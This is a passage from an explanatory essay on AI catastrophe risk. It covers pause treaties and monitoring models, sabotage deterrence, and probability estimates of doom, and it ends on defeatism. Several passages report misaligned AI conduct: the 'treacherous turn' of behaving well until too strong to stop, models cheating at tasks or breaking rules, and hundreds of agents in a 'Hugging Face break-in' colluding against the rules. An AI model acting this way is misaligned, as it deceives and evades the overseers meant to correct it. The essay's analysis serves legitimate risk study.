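The follower starts six months behind the leader. It advances through its own research and by copying the leader, and copying supplies 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

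Gan runs the model under two assumptions about how the danger ends. In one, the first country to reach the top of the scale also makes the other country's AI safe, perhaps by intervening against it. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself.

| | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
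| The leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

On the first assumption, a joint pause of 12 months gives 27%, hardly better than the leader pausing alone, because either way the leader finishes first and so removes the danger from its rival. But a joint pause can last longer, since a leader that paused alone for more than 12 months would fall behind.

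The figures depend heavily on numbers that Gan chose or borrowed. He took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, along with a 75% chance of catastrophe for a leader that develops AI at full speed. He also set the value of safety research so that a 12-month stop would cut that 75% to 40%. The AI Futures Project had suggested 40% for a different policy, in which outside assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it. Because Gan built in a large benefit from pausing, the model could not have shown that pauses do little good.

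When Gan stretches the 18 months to 36, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 87% for a race, from 29% to 49% for a pause by the leader alone, and from 7% to 26% for a 24-month joint pause. The order of the options stays the same. Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the risk.

The paper's main contribution is about cheating. In its central example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other does not respond in time. If inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and the payoff falls to 1. When p is the chance of getting caught in time, keeping to the agreement is at least as good as cheating if:

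2.5 ≥ p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2, so p ≥ 0.32

Inspectors need only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a cheating follower before it catches up with the frozen leader. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheated later in the pause would catch up sooner. Inspectors would then have to work faster, which costs more, and neither country will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing.

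| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and at least one country would then rather race than bear it. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart after an alarm, the agreement could last only 10.9 months. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at the assumed cost. Requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader would let the agreement last up to 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more.

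Gan acknowledges that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence. The example also uses lower risks than the rest of the paper, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80% in the simulation. With the simulation's risks, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join such a deadly race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. An agreement would then be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research had made a race more survivable. If developing AI at full speed carried a 25% risk instead of 75%, the countries would gain so little from cooperating that the agreement would fail almost at once.

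The figure of 18.9 months therefore does not indicate how long a real treaty would last. The finding that countries have less and less time to respond is more reliable, since it appears in every version Gan tried in which they had any time at all. Their time shrinks because computing power grows, so a treaty that also stopped new data centres should last longer than one that only stopped training. The AI Futures Project has proposed a verified five-year pause, which would need limits on new data centres or much cheaper inspections.

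Deterrence in the model also falls well short of prevention. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The agreement holds because a country that cheats loses more than it gains on average, so a government that valued victory more or feared disaster less than Gan assumes might cheat anyway.

In the same model, domestic rules can backfire when a foreign rival keeps racing. A legal ceiling on monthly risk cuts the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, but raises the combined danger from 80% to 97%. The ceiling delays the leader mostly near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous, which gives the reckless follower time to catch up. A steadier rule, which allots 5% of computing power to making AI more capable and 25% to safety throughout, lowers the combined danger to 41%. These figures depend on the same borrowed inputs and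 on the assumption that the first to finish ends the danger. But they give lawmakers a reason to consider when a rule would slow development, as well as by how much.

### Threatened sabotage

Countries that can't agree might still restrain each other by force. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describe a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one country seemed close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. A government that expected this would have little reason to try to build such AI.

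Governments could restrain each other's AI development by threatening sabotage, which requires neither a treaty nor trust. Carlsmith counts it as a serious advantage that such a standoff could grow out of existing rivalries. The threat could restrain even a government that thinks AI is harmless, because it would still not want to lose its data centres.

He nevertheless finds the arrangement "dangerously unstable" at first glance, because it lasts only while countries can't defend their projects. A government could bury its data centres, scatter them across many sites, or use AI to strengthen its computer security. A rival that saw these defences going up would have reason to attack before they were finished. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise warn that advances in technology could make deterrence temporary. Better algorithms also weaken deterrence, since a project that needs fewer chips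 has fewer targets to attack.

It would also be hard to know when to attack. A training run that will produce superintelligence may look much like one that will produce a better office assistant, whereas a nuclear strike is unmistakable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of two countries has a 5% chance per year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to win and attacking. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years is then 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If both countries had nuclear weapons, any such attack could start a much larger war.

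Threats may work better to back up an agreement than to replace one. Carlsmith suggests that countries could build approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that if one country threw out inspectors, the other could destroy its data centres. Both sides would know in advance which act would trigger an attack, but the arrangement would not help against hidden projects.

### Harms that restraint can cause

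Carlsmith's most salient worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can approve or forbid AI projects without running one itself. No neutral authority can do this between countries, so a strict regime might lead governments to merge their work into one project or rely on the strongest country to enforce the rules. Whoever was in charge could end up with both the most powerful AI and the right to stop anyone else from building it. Carlsmith worries about this even if a democracy is in charge.

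Carlsmith suggests splitting oversight between several bodies, publishing what they do, and giving the rules an expiry date. Unrestrained development could also concentrate power in a company or a single government, and a slower pace would give people more time to build checks against that. He does not claim to know which effect is larger.

Restarting would be difficult even if a pause went well. Suppose the United States believed it could safely build the next generation of AI and submitted its safety case to an international body. The inspectors would need to see how the system worked, and some of them might be Chinese citizens or secretly report to Beijing. American officials would have to assume the methods would leak. If China had a secret project, the leak would speed it up and shorten how long the pause could safely last. China would have the same fear about its own submissions.

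The countries could avoid this by sharing everything, but the leader would then give up its advantage in algorithms and so lose more than if everyone froze in place. Its security services would find that hard to accept, particularly if an authoritarian rival gained. Sharing could also undermine the agreement, since in Gan's model a pause between near equals needs more monitoring and ends sooner. The countries could instead make no provision for restarting, but Carlsmith doubts that a complete halt could last for decades, and researchers would need some access to advanced AI to learn how to make it safe. He hopes that AI tools might one day check a safety case without revealing its secrets, or that governments might find assessors whom both sides trust, but neither solution exists yet.

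A long pause can also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. If computing power doubled every six months during a two-year pause, it would end up 16 times as great, and in Gan's model, research at the same level of capability would then go four times as fast as before. People would have had no practice with the systems in between. Carlsmith therefore prefers rules that apply again at each new level of capability over one long halt that everyone expects to end the problem. Developers would take a step, show that it was safe, and wait for approval before the next one. That would avoid much of the jump, but the two rivals would have to solve the problem of secrets again at every step.

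## Whether the parts together make catastrophe the default outcome

Fast progress, weak control, competition and doubtful brakes each raise the risk of catastrophe, but none shows how large the total risk is. Philosophers and AI researchers have estimated it at anywhere from well under 1% to over 90%. They disagree partly because they assume different things about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe, and partly because some start by asking how humanity could die and others by asking how it could survive.

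### What Bostrom and MIRI claim

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?" His argument has three parts. The first superintelligence might gain such a lead that nobody could stop it from shaping the future. Almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily care about people. And almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources, including the land and energy people need to live.

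The first superintelligence could therefore have both the power and a reason to do things that would kill everyone. This describes a possibility without giving its probability. Bostrom used it to argue that superintelligence needs careful design and governance, so his claim is about the default outcome if no one makes that effort. A reader can accept it and still expect people to take the necessary care.

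Bostrom answers the objection that developers would test a system before releasing it by describing what he calls the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well only until it is too strong to stop. Taken to its limit, this reply would mean that no amount of good behavior could count as evidence of safety, which seems too strong.

MIRI goes further than Bostrom. *The Problem* calls extinction the default outcome if governments do not halt development, and MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response in the near term. This is close to a present-course default because it allows for the safety work that companies are likely to do, but it assumes that governments do not act. Someone who thinks they might act would have to adjust the figure. For example, if the risk is 90% without government action and 10% with it, and there is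 a 40% chance of action, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls human extinction the default consequence of artificial superintelligence. The 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI makes a similar claim in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is easy to overlook that both claims are about what happens if superintelligence is built, and don't address how likely that is.

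### Multiplying premises and multiplying failures

In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six premises. He estimated the probability that each would be true by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones were.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% |
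| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligning it is much harder than building a misaligned version that people would still want to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Reviewers using the same six premises reached estimates that differed by a factor of roughly a million, so breaking the question into parts did little to produce agreement.

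In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four layers of protection that would all have to fail for catastrophe to happen. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If AI did become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

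If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Cappelen and his co-authors also work through some views in which the chance of failure differs between layers.

| | Science stops AI | Humanity bans it | Alignment works | Oversight works | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
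| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Small disagreements compound quickly. The pessimist is nine times as doubtful as the strong optimist about each layer, but thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely. (The paper mistakenly applies that figure to survival, which the optimist thinks is only about three times as likely.)

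Cappelen and colleagues think a risk of catastrophe of at least 5% is hard to avoid. Suppose there is an 80% chance that science or a ban prevents extremely powerful AI. Keeping the total risk below 5% would still require more than 75% confidence that alignment or oversight would work in the remaining 20% of cases.

Their figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, while theirs cover the next few thousand years, which leaves far more time for something to go wrong. Their definition of catastrophe includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but it excludes a future in which AI rules politically and people still run their private lives.

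### When one failure makes the others more likely

Multiplying the four 50% chances together is correct only if each layer still has a 50% chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed. But the same cause could weaken several layers at once. A race between countries, for example, would bring more money into AI research, make a ban harder to agree on, and leave less time for alignment and oversight.

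Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals are equally likely to cooperate or race. Each layer fails 20% of the time if they cooperate and 80% of the time if they race, so it still fails half the time overall. The chance that all four fail is now:

0.5 × 0.2⁴ + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 21%

That is more than three times the figure for independent layers. If one layer has failed, the rivals are more likely to be racing, which raises the chance that the next layer fails from 50% to 68%. If all four layers depended entirely on whether the rivals cooperated, they would either all hold or all fail, and the risk would be 50%.

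Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, points to a more specific link between oversight and alignment. The best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which would not help if nobody knew how to align it. Suppose half of the ways oversight could succeed depend on aligned AI. Oversight then has only a 25% chance of working if alignment fails, and the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If a third depend on alignment, a third on a ban and a third on neither, the risk is 10.4%. Grossi's point is consistent with the formula of Cappelen and his co-authors, which already makes each chance conditional on the earlier failures. He shows that 50% is too generous a guess for oversight, even for someone who knows very little.

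Trying to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads people to try to ban advanced AI. Research loses its funding, but a powerful system arrives anyway, mostly through AI improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date.

Cappelen and colleagues describe how a safety success could lead to a later catastrophe. In their example, safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans further development, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to push for a ban when an accident occurs, but they do not recommend causing accidents or letting them happen.

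An average risk can also mislead when the strength of the layers is uncertain. Suppose each of four independent layers is equally likely to be strong (a 10% chance of failing) or weak (a 90% chance). The average risk that all four fail is still 6.25%. But in 11 of the 16 possible combinations the risk is below 1%, and about two-thirds of the average comes from the one combination in which every layer is weak. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates finds that modelling uncertainty statistically shifts the overall distribution towards low risk in this way.

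This is a reason to think humanity is probably in one of the safer situations, but it doesn't justify planning on that assumption, because people who can't tell which situation they are in still have to take the average across all of them into account. They would also gain a lot from research that could let them find out.

### Why the framing changes the answer

Carlsmith and *AI Survival Stories* both multiply the chances that things go wrong, but they leave out different things. Carlsmith's premises describe one route to catastrophe and omit others, such as terrorists using AI to design a plague. The four layers in *AI Survival Stories* omit ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, therefore treats the premise method as giving a lower bound on the risk and the survival stories as giving an upper bound. He suggests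 using both. Someone who got 5% from the premises and 20% from the layers, for the same period and the same definition of catastrophe, would conclude that the risk is between the two.

Dung gives an example of a missing survival story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones keep the others in check. In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree to add it as a fifth layer. If that layer had a 50% chance of failing, it would halve the 6.25% risk.

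They offer a simple reason to think many systems might be safer than one. Suppose half of all superintelligent systems turn out aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 50% chance of survival. If there are many and they bargain, the aligned half might get about half the available resources, and humanity would survive. But the systems might fight instead of bargaining, and the misaligned ones might be able to kill everyone even if aligned ones exist. The aligned ones might also be weaker, if making an AI safe means making it less capable.

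Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but don't think it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host considers illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a completely different reason. The comparison is not very reassuring, because hosts know a lot about why people miss parties, while nobody has any experience of superintelligence arriving.

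Unknown ways to survive are hard to include in a risk estimate. Grossi shows that adding a catch-all layer of "other survival stories" with a 50% chance of success cuts the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.4%. He concludes that nobody has a sensible basis for choosing a number. Unknown routes to catastrophe are also hard to include, and they would raise the risk.

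The framing also affects who has to prove what. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, Vredenburgh (2025) observes that people debating AI usually assume humanity will survive and ask what might destroy it. In the survival stories, the starting assumption is that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and the question is what might prevent this. Cappelen and his co-authors see that as an advantage because it makes optimists defend their own assumptions.

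Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Svarc points out that countries often have conflicting goals without wiping each other out. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries hold back partly because their rivals could hurt them, and people may be unable to hurt a far more powerful AI. The reply is fair for superintelligence, but it assumes the AI would be willing to destroy humanity if it could, which is part of what Svarc disputes.

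The choice of framing affects the risk estimate. If someone who knows nothing about AI gives every item on a list a 50% chance, Carlsmith's six premises produce a risk of 1.6%, and the four survival layers produce 6.25%. But the risk would be 94% if the same person instead listed four things that must all go right for humanity to survive, such as sound alignment methods, careful companies, no use of AI for terrorism and no war over AI.

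Dividing the argument into premises differently also changes the result, because each extra premise lowers the estimated risk unless it is certain. Yudkowsky describes a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an outcome they doubt into many steps and give each a moderate probability, but forget that the later steps may become much more likely if the early ones happen. The opposite mistake is to list many separate ways to die and forget that a precaution against one may also prevent the others.

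The numbers mean more when evidence supports each one. Records of how often testers find a hidden aim in a model, for example, are evidence about oversight, whereas a guess of 50% only reflects ignorance. People who agreed on what could happen and how likely it was would reach the same total however they added up the probabilities.

### What experts estimate

Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, in the largest survey of its kind. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The table compares answers to two of the survey's questions with forecasts from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events.

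| Who answered | Question | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will advances in AI cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Will people's inability to control advanced AI cause the same outcome? | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | 0.4% |

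The first two answers are inconsistent. A catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than all kinds combined. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the result suggests that many people do not have a settled estimate and that mentioning a specific danger makes it seem more likely.

Researchers also disagree a lot, which a single average doesn't show. When Grace's team asked about the next 100 years, the median estimate was 5% but the mean was about 14%, because some researchers gave very high figures. That mean is close to the 15% that Roussel and colleagues used in their model of the race.

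Surveys that do not ask for a probability are harder to interpret. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who work on AI and language agreed at least weakly that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% and someone who thinks it is 40% could both call that plausible.

The same expert sometimes gives very different figures. According to *The Problem*, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said he would tell governments there was a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years. In April 2024, he put the existential threat at more than 50%, without giving a timeframe. Bengio has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at about 20%.

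None of these groups has a proven record on this question. Superforecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress, which makes their low figures less reassuring. AI researchers know more about the technology, but not necessarily about how governments and companies would respond to a crisis. All the surveys are also too old to reflect the Hugging Face break-in, AI's growing share of research or the pauses of 2026. Those events might have raised some people's estimates and lowered others', so the medians are a poor guide to what experts think now.

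### A lower estimate, one stage at a time

An online review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. The reviewer names five things that could prevent this and estimates how likely each one is if the others fail.

| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent AI that pursues goals | 10% |
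| Current training methods are good enough | 70% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% |

The reviewer puts the risk at 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. Like Pope, the reviewer doubts the comparison with human evolution, and also expects AI to help with the remaining research. Even someone who expected each stage to go wrong 90% of the time would get only 59%, well short of the near-certainty in the book. The reviewer adds that people have often predicted the end of the world and have always been wrong. That is some reason for doubt, but the record could not include a correct prediction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

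The middle of the estimate is its weakest part. If current training methods fail, the most likely reason is that alignment is hard, which would also make better methods less likely to succeed. Lowering the chances for better methods and for a shutdown to 40% each would triple the risk to 7.8%.

OpenAI's short pauses after the Hugging Face break-in are some evidence against a lasting shutdown. But the agents were not trying to take over the world, and an actual attempt might provoke a stronger response.

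The 2.6% also leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI. The reviewer adds roughly 8% for those, which brings the reviewer's total to about 10%. The reviewer calls even the 2.6% risk "insane" and compares it to putting the whole world in a car with a ten-year-old at the wheel.

Another online essay, from 2026, argues that the risk of extinction on the current course is at least 25%. Its author compares AI companies with fields that have solved hard problems, such as cryptography, where experts usually spend two to five years trying to break a new code before anyone relies on it. AI companies spend more than 100 times as much on making AI capable as on making it safe, and have dropped safety commitments that became inconvenient. The author thinks survival on this course would depend mostly on luck, and Holden Karnofsky believes luck might be enough.

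This is good evidence that companies are taking too little care, but it does not show how much care is necessary. In Carlsmith's terms, it is evidence about the competence profile, not the problem profile. If alignment is easy, even careless companies might manage it.

The evidence does not show that catastrophe is the default on the present course, if "default" means more likely than not. With the reviewer's five stages, the risk passes 50% only if each stage has about an 87% chance of going wrong. MIRI's leaders are roughly that pessimistic, but most of the researchers Grace surveyed were not. The case for treating catastrophe as the default when planning is much stronger, because even a 2.6% risk is far more than regulators would accept for an aircraft, and nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe.

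### Catastrophe without a single takeover

These calculations mostly treat catastrophe as something powerful AI does to humanity. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks a bad outcome would more likely come from many problems combining. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which had one trigger but grew out of tensions that had built up for years.

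In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and the backlash slows data centre construction. Companies keep their scarce computing power for their richest customers. Then terrorists use AI in a serious attack, and the US government restricts all new models. The best systems are now secret and serve only the laboratories and the military. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

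No AI in this story has to escape or want power, so none of the four layers would necessarily prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not count a nuclear war that the United States and China start over AI before either has extremely powerful systems. But not every hot mess would be a catastrophe in the sense of extinction or permanent disempowerment, because a war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors who could rebuild.

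Barak expects that things will more likely than not go well. He sees the failures of current models as "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but does not secretly pursue an unrelated aim. If so, developers could use one AI to monitor another without worrying that the two would conspire. The Hugging Face agents partly fit this view, since their aim was related to their test. But hundreds of them worked together against the rules, so developers can't assume that an AI monitor would never conspire with the AI it monitors.

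Slow risks are also harder to act on. Vredenburgh distinguishes decisive risks, which strike all at once, from accumulative ones, which build up over time. If the danger grows a little each year, no single year's progress looks bad enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that each year of development also makes later development more likely, because society comes to depend on AI. A sensible rule would count that indirect effect and set a limit in advance. They admit it would be hard to tell in practice when the limit had been reached.

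The online essay *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* makes a gloomier case. Its author expects most biological humans to die or die out within 10 to 80 years, even if the arrival of superintelligence goes well at first. In this scenario, AI systems are fairly kind, people can test and control them, and good defences stop any that try to seize power, but nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority governs all the systems.

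AI systems can copy and change themselves, and some will be more inclined than others to spread and gather resources. Suppose those systems start with 1% of all resources and double their share every year in absolute terms, while the rest double theirs every two years. The faster-growing systems would hold half of all resources after about 13 years. At first everyone can grow by using untouched parts of the solar system, but once those run out, the faster-growing systems can expand only by taking what others have. Evolution would then favour whatever competes best, and ordinary people would be too slow and weak to defend their share.

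The argument depends on nobody stopping the greedy systems while they are still weak. The essay's author agrees that a coalition controlling the other 99% could solve the problem by setting and enforcing limits, but worries that AI systems think so fast that a year's delay could be equivalent to centuries. By then, few of them might still care about people. Some groups of humans also have far more children than others without taking over the world, though AI systems could copy themselves much faster than humans reproduce.

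The author claims only moderate confidence, and some of the outcomes in the essay, such as people choosing to become digital minds, might not be catastrophes. A commenter who favours muddling through doubts that anyone can plan that far ahead. Someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 might have foreseen trains, but not everything that followed.

Whether catastrophe is the default can therefore depend on the length of time considered. If the safeguards had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, the total risk would be about 5% over 50 years but 63% over 1,000 years. If people also reduced that yearly chance by 2% every year, the total risk would stay below 5% however long the safeguards were needed.

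## Whether defeatism is a mistake

Defeatism means treating a bad outcome as settled, and so giving up on preventing it or never trying. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% can still work to lower it. A high risk alone does not justify giving up, because the value of trying depends on how much people can still reduce the risk. A treaty that cut the risk of extinction from 90% to 80% would save as many lives on average as one that cut it from 20% to 10%.

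### Alignment and restraint

People can be defeatist about alignment, believing that it will fail whatever researchers do, or about restraint, believing that nobody can slow AI development and so nobody should try. Many people hold one of these views and reject the other.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no one can solve alignment once and for all, because people's values conflict and change, leaving AI no fixed target to match. Computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine, for every sufficiently complex program, whether it will always meet even a fixed target. Rare failures also add up. If AI agents took a billion actions a day and one in a million went badly wrong, that would be 1,000 bad failures a day.

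Großmann still wants technical work on alignment to continue, alongside political and institutional measures, because he sees safety as a job that never ends. The proofs he cites also leave more room for success than his title suggests because, as he acknowledges, they concern the worst case. Similarly, no general method can tell whether any given computer program will eventually stop running, yet engineers write plenty of reliable programs.

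MIRI also doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time, so it wants to stop AI development until they do. A supporter who replied to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that if people can't speed up alignment, they have to slow down work on capabilities.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, took nearly the opposite position in January 2026. He thought humanity's odds were good if it acted decisively and carefully, but he called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He did think democracies could slow down slightly if they denied their rivals advanced chips for a few years, and that they could use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

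In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to both kinds of defeatism. He expected alignment to fail, and he thought that if the more careful companies backed off, a less careful one would destroy the world about a year later. Yet his *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* called on governments to shut down AI development and to be willing, if necessary, to attack a data centre that broke the rules. Amodei also changed his view, and called for a slowdown that September. Confident claims about what is politically possible can go out of date quickly, though neither change shows that a worldwide slowdown would work.

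### The success curve

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity". He measured dignity by the log-odds of survival. If p is the chance that humanity survives, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds, x, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The chance of survival is then:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

On a graph, this is an S-shaped curve, almost flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the same amount of improvement matters much more in the middle than at either end.

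| Change in log-odds | Chance of survival before | Chance after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| −2 to −1 | 12% | 27% | 15 |
| 0 to 1 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 4 to 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |

Yudkowsky put humanity's log-odds of survival so low that doubling the chance would take it "from 0% to 0%", since both figures round to zero. It is hard to keep working for such a small gain. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* lists three ways to cope: changing one's psychology, which is difficult; changing one's beliefs by finding something to hope for; or changing one's goal. Yudkowsky changed the goal to raising the log-odds, so that a one-unit gain counts for as much at −5 as at 0.

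Yudkowsky also had a reason for this that would appeal to someone who cared only about survival, so it may be more than a trick to keep up morale. His view of the problem might be wrong in some way that makes survival easier, but people could take advantage of that only if they had already done serious research and kept an honest picture of the situation. He didn't expect such luck, because he thinks people who misunderstand a difficult problem usually find it harder than they expected.

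However, he wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, and that he was now trying a little less hard. The curve gives some support for doing less, though not for doing nothing, when the odds are very poor, since one unit of improvement adds about 20 times as many percentage points at 0 as at −5.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's odds and his aim for the sake of argument, but objects that talk of dignity is depressing and demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who is behind can look for a play that wins if that card turns up.

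The curve also doesn't show how much work it takes to gain a unit of log-odds. One research paper might raise the log-odds of survival by a thousandth, and a treaty might raise them by three. If they started at −5, the treaty would raise the chance of survival from 0.7% to 12%, so even a strong pessimist could have good reason to campaign for it.

Nobody knows where humanity is on the curve, either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is an 80% chance that the log-odds of survival are −5 and a 20% chance that they are 0. Raising the log-odds by 1 then raises the chance of survival by 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 23.1, or about 5.5 percentage points. More than four-fifths of that gain comes from the hopeful case, although it is much less likely. Someone certain of the gloomy case would expect the same improvement to add only 1.1 points.

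### Whether luck could be enough

Holden Karnofsky replied to Yudkowsky in 2023 that humanity could succeed without much dignity. He thought people had a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on extinction risk from AI hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. He believes humanity is near the middle of the success curve, where extra work does the most good.

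In Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, companies first build AI of roughly human ability that does what people want. It might learn the ordinary human idea of doing what a supervisor hopes for, and deceiving its supervisors might be too hard to be worthwhile. Companies could also train "watchdog" systems to argue that other systems are dangerous, and people could check a random sample of the arguments in depth.

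Well-behaved systems would then greatly outnumber badly behaved ones and could do a lot of safety research. They might find a cheap alignment method that kept working as AI improved, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments imposed strict rules. They might also become so good at fixing security flaws that people could contain even very capable AI. Karnofsky thinks any one of these could be enough to make misaligned AI rare.

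He expects the process to look messy up close, with weak rules and some reckless people at even the best companies. But flawed safeguards could still prevent a catastrophe, just as a mosquito net with large holes can still prevent malaria, and the catastrophe might not happen even without them.

Karnofsky considers three objections. AI might pass human ability too quickly for this help to matter, even human-level AI might be hard to build without dangerous ambitions, and a few misaligned systems might defeat many aligned ones. He thinks each is less than 50% likely to be right. But if each has a 40% chance of being right, they are independent, and any one would be fatal, the chance of escaping all three is 0.6³, or about 22%. Survival can therefore be unlikely even when each objection is probably wrong, though 22% is far from hopeless.

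Part of Karnofsky's case is also weaker now. In early 2023, companies trained their best models mostly to predict text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for its results. Karnofsky thought this was favourable because it gave models few chances to earn rewards by deceiving people. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and the leading companies now commonly use reinforcement learning.

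Someone who thinks only a miracle can save humanity might concentrate on buying time and finding brilliant researchers. If Karnofsky is right, more ordinary work matters too, such as improving computer security, setting standards and explaining the risks clearly to officials.

### The 2026 debate over whether the cause is lost

*Have we already lost?* (2026) is a series of online essays by someone who helped propose the safety policies that AI companies later adopted. It asks whether doom is already likely and out of the AI safety community's control. The author answers no, but finds the question hard to avoid.

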